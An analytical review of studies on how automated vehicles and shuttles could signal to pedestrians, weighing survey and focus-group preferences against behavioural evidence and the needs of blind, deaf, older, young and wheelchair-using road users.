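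CityMobil2, a European project, ran small automated shuttles in La Rochelle, Lausanne and the Greek city of Trikala between late 2014 and early 2016. The shuttles travelled at around 10 km/h with an operator on board. In *What externally presented information do VRUs require*, Merat, Louw and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 664 pedestrians and cyclists there who had each ridden a shuttle at least once. (VRUs are vulnerable road users.) Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to know five things about the shuttle, once for a street with a marked shuttle lane and once for a space the shuttle shared with people on foot.

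| What the shuttle would tell people | Shared space | Marked lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is about to move off | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

Four of the five messages in this survey have almost the same average score, and only speed is clearly lower, perhaps because anyone can see that a shuttle is slow. The averages therefore don't support the summaries of the survey, including the paper's own abstract, that put detection first. Detection was near the top in La Rochelle, together with turning.

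Most respondents also believed that they had priority over the shuttle in shared space, so "it has detected me" would have meant much the same to them as "it will let me go". On an ordinary road, a car may detect a pedestrian and still not yield, so the ratings only weakly support putting a detection signal on cars.

People in the three cities wanted the shuttle to signal in different ways. In Lausanne they preferred lights to sounds for showing that it was stopping or turning, or that it had detected them. In La Rochelle and Trikala they preferred sounds for showing that it had detected them or was moving off, though only narrowly in Trikala. Sound makes some sense for moving off, because a person beside a parked shuttle may be looking elsewhere. Respondents generally preferred lights and beeps to text or speech.

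### Fourteen people and twenty designs

Schwartz and Gronier held their focus groups online in April 2021 but did not publish the results until December 2025. Two groups of seven French speakers, aged 25 to 62, looked at pictures of twenty external signals, read how each one worked, and voted for the ones they found safest and easiest to understand.

All 14 participants chose a green pedestrian crossing projected onto the road, on both counts. The most popular light design got ten votes on each count, and the most popular text design got eight. Since the participants had just read an explanation of every design, their votes are weak evidence that a stranger would understand the designs. They also voted on a shared online whiteboard, so they may have influenced each other. A green crossing would break the UN rule that projected symbols must be white, and the participants wondered whether it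 would be visible in sunlight.

Schwartz and Gronier compare the vote with a test-track study by Sahaï and colleagues (2024), in which people met a real self-driving car that used projections and other signals. Most people worked out roughly what the signals meant, but they did not report feeling significantly safer with them.

Everyone in the groups voted for a projected crossing, but their other advice conflicts with that vote. They wanted automated vehicles to let pedestrians cross every time, slow down gradually, stop well back, and signal only in the extreme case where they could not stop. A car that followed this advice would never project a crossing. One participant thought people would need no visual feedback at all after five or six years.

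### What a stated preference is evidence of

People can like a signal without using it. De Winter and Dodou report that in the street trial by Cefkin and colleagues, people who had not noticed the light strip mostly liked the idea of it. In the shuttle trial by Forke and colleagues, 25 of 30 people called the signals necessary or helpful, but only 16 said the signals made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. If the same 30 people answered both questions, at least nine approved of the signals without reporting this benefit.

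Questions about signals also tend to leave out the drawbacks. Someone who says yes to more information in a questionnaire does not have to put up with the extra lights, the noise or the chance of a false message, so it is not surprising that 23 of the 28 people in the Delft and Munich experiment ranked having no signal last. People in San Francisco and Santa Monica who lived next to beeping and honking robotaxis did have to put up with the noise, and they complained. A better question would make people choose, for instance between a car that announces every stop and a quieter street.

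People also describe their own habits unreliably. Schwartz and Gronier cite a study in which 84% of people questioned at one zebra crossing said they tried to make eye contact with drivers, although pedestrians often cannot see a driver's eyes.

Surveys are better at finding problems that designers have overlooked. The French-speaking groups asked which of several waiting pedestrians a signal was for. They pointed out that a light which changes from "stop" to "go" in the same place does not help colour-blind people. Six of the 14 mentioned how quiet electric cars are, and one had nearly been run over by a car they had not heard. Feelings matter too, because people who fear driverless cars may walk less, even if those cars would never hit them.

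### Sixteen researchers and their doubts

Tabone and colleagues (2021) collected the views of sixteen human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together. Most thought that automated vehicles should or would carry external signals, but as a backup to the cues from the vehicle's motion. Most also opposed text, which takes time to read and needs translating, although several experiments had found that text worked well or that people preferred it.

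Some had deeper doubts. Josef Krems and Claudia Ackermann would avoid signals unless someone showed that the benefits were large, because new signals tend to add work and confusion. Azra Habibovic was unsure whether cars would need them once automated driving matured, and noted that nobody knew how signals would affect behaviour in the long term. Marjan Hagenzieker expected the need for signals to shrink as pedestrians gained experience.

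Marieke Martens argued that cars should show what they will do next, not tell people they have been detected. People often ask to be told, but she thought this could lead to misunderstandings and unsafe situations. Natasha Merat, who led the CityMobil2 survey, said in the same paper that pedestrians report detection as important, and that the difficulty is telling several people at once. Both can be right, because pedestrians who ask "has it seen me?" usually want to know whether it is safe to go, and a signal that the car is stopping tells them this more directly.

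Expert opinion has its own limits. Tabone summarized the group's consensus as being that level 4 vehicles would take decades to reach the roads, but Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. That forecast was about engineering and business, and the researchers' judgements about pedestrians are closer to their field. But they had no fleet to observe, so their expectations about how people would get used to driverless cars were also guesses.

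### Who the studies leave out

Tran and colleagues reviewed 563 publications mainly about external signals, from a search that ended in July 2025. Thirty looked at age, 11 at ability (mobility, the senses and cognition) and 10 at culture, which together make up at most 51 publications, or 9%. More than half of the 563 had first authors based in Germany, the United States or the Netherlands, so ten studies of culture seems especially few.

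Leaving people out of the tests affects the designs. In *Including People with Impairments from the Start*, Colley, Walch and colleagues (2019) reviewed the signals proposed in 29 publications and found that over 65% relied on sight alone.

### Blind and low-vision pedestrians

The case against external signals rests largely on the fact that pedestrians can watch how a car moves. Blind pedestrians cannot do this, and they could never use a driver's nod either. They rely on sound, which tells them that a car is coming, roughly where it is, and whether it is speeding up or slowing down. An electric car gives them much less of this information and may be silent when stopped, so a blind person at the kerb cannot easily tell whether it is waiting for them or has gone.

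A sound or spoken message would therefore help a blind person more than a sighted one, who can see that the car has stopped. Colley, Walch and colleagues worked with blind and low-vision people on this problem in *Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments*. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colley's workshop participants liked speech best among the sound designs, and that a follow-up in virtual reality suggested that messages with more content took less mental effort.

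People don't have to learn what speech means, as they might with other sounds. Xu and colleagues describe a video study by Dey and colleagues in which many people heard a bell as calm and friendly, while others heard it as an urgent warning. But a spoken "safe to cross" is an instruction, with the same risks as "walk" on a display. A blind pedestrian is also less able to check whether a second car is coming in the next lane.

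### When every car talks

The main objection to sound is that many cars would use it at once. If a car arrived every four seconds in each of two lanes and played a two-second spoken message, an average of one message would be playing at any moment. Don Norman and Colleen Emmenegger, two of the sixteen researchers, warned that the result might be "confusion and chaos". Blind pedestrians, whom the messages are meant to help, would suffer most, because the speech would cover the tyre and motor noise they listen for. Fuller messages, which were found easier to follow, would make this worse because they take longer to play.

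Cars could play spoken messages only when they have stopped for somebody, which would remove most of the noise on a moving street. They could also aim the sound. Tran and colleagues list a Kia design with directed warning sounds and a Volvo design that combines directional ultrasound with visual signals, but both were only concepts. A motor sound that falls in pitch as the car slows, like the one Moore and colleagues tried at Stanford, would give blind people some of the information that others get from seeing the car brake.

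Phones and vibration avoid the noise. One member of Schwartz and Gronier's groups imagined a watch that vibrates when it is safe to cross, and others wanted a blind person's cane to vibrate. Tran and colleagues report the usual objection, that it is unrealistic to expect pedestrians to carry special devices. That is a good argument against relying on vibration for everyone, but it applies less to people who already carry a cane.

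It is harder to make clear which car a message comes from. Martin Baumann, another of the sixteen, thought it would not help much to hear that a vehicle from the right will stop without knowing which one. A sighted person can look, but a blind person would need a message that covers every lane they are about to cross. That would require information from all the approaching vehicles, including those that people drive, so it may be better to put the signal at the crossing than on any single car.

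### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

Deaf pedestrians may lose more than others when no driver is visible, although they can still see a car brake. Xu and colleagues cite a field study by Pecchini and Giuliani, who found that deaf and hard-of-hearing people sought eye contact with drivers and used hand gestures to make them slow down or stop. Most pedestrians rarely gesture in ordinary traffic.

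Xu and colleagues tested signals in virtual reality with 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing. The car showed nothing, a light, a light with text, or a light with a symbol, each with or without speech. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants spent longer looking at the car than the others. Both visual signals and speech raised trust and the feeling of safety, but only the visual signals led people to step into the road sooner and spend less time looking at the car.

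The last result may matter most for deaf people, who have to look for a second car because they cannot hear it, and cannot do so while watching the first. The effect of speech on trust is harder to interpret. It was found across all 32 participants, half of them hearing, so it does not show that speech reassured the deaf participants. Speech is also another signal that people rated well although it did not affect when they crossed.

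### Children and older people

Children are bad at detecting fast-approaching vehicles, so an early signal might help them, but several of the researchers in Tabone's paper worried about how children would react to one. Shuchisnigdha Deb thought that children might gather round a smiling car to explore it, and that some would assume an automated vehicle will always stop. Habibovic suggested that children could learn the signals at school age, as they learn traffic lights. Neville Stanton wanted the same design for all ages, to avoid confusion. John D. Lee wanted designers to test on children and older people first, because a signal that these groups grasp quickly would probably suit everyone else.

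Lee's proposal seems more useful, since showing that a single design works for all ages requires testing it on the youngest and oldest pedestrians. In the CityMobil2 survey, about 17 of the 664 respondents were under 16 and about 32 were 65 or over, with nearly all of the older group in La Rochelle. Merat and colleagues found that age made no significant difference to the ratings, but their oldest category started at 45, so the finding is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

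According to research that Schwartz and Gronier cite, older pedestrians tend to prefer explicit signals and take longer to decide, while younger ones rely more on the vehicle's speed and path. Older pedestrians also trusted the signal more in Hensch and colleagues' car-park videos, so a signal could help them most when it works but also mislead them most when it fails.

A car that stops 2.5 m away and gives two seconds' warning before it pulls off leaves a pedestrian 3.8 seconds to cross, which is enough at an ordinary walking pace. Someone walking at 0.8 m/s needs 4.4 seconds to clear a 3.5 m lane, so they would still be in front of the car. If the car stops 8 m back, they have 5.3 seconds. Stopping farther back helps slow walkers more than a clearer message would, because it gives them time whether or not they notice a signal.

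### Wheelchair users and people with intellectual disabilities

Wheelchair users often have to cross at a dropped kerb, so where a car stops can matter as much to them as whether it stops. A car that stops across the dropped kerb blocks their way, however clearly it signals. Sitting also makes it harder for wheelchair users to see over parked cars, and they may need both hands to move and so be unable to wave. Xu and colleagues mention a project by Asha and colleagues that explored such needs with a wheelchair user. Working with one person is a good way to discover requirements, but it cannot show how common they are.

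Xu and colleagues also describe an online video study by Haimerl and colleagues that compared people with and without intellectual disabilities. Sound alone did worse than a visual signal or a combination of the two, but blind people need sound.

The usual recommendation is to combine visual and audible signals so that they serve everybody, and researchers who have worked with disabled people generally agree. But in the video study by Dey and colleagues that included the bell, combined signals were no more effective than single ones, and participants' comments suggested that the combination could be overwhelming. A car could keep its lights on for everyone and add sound only when a person asks for it, through a phone or a button at the crossing. Blind people would then have to carry the phone or find the button, which sighted pedestrians would not have to do.
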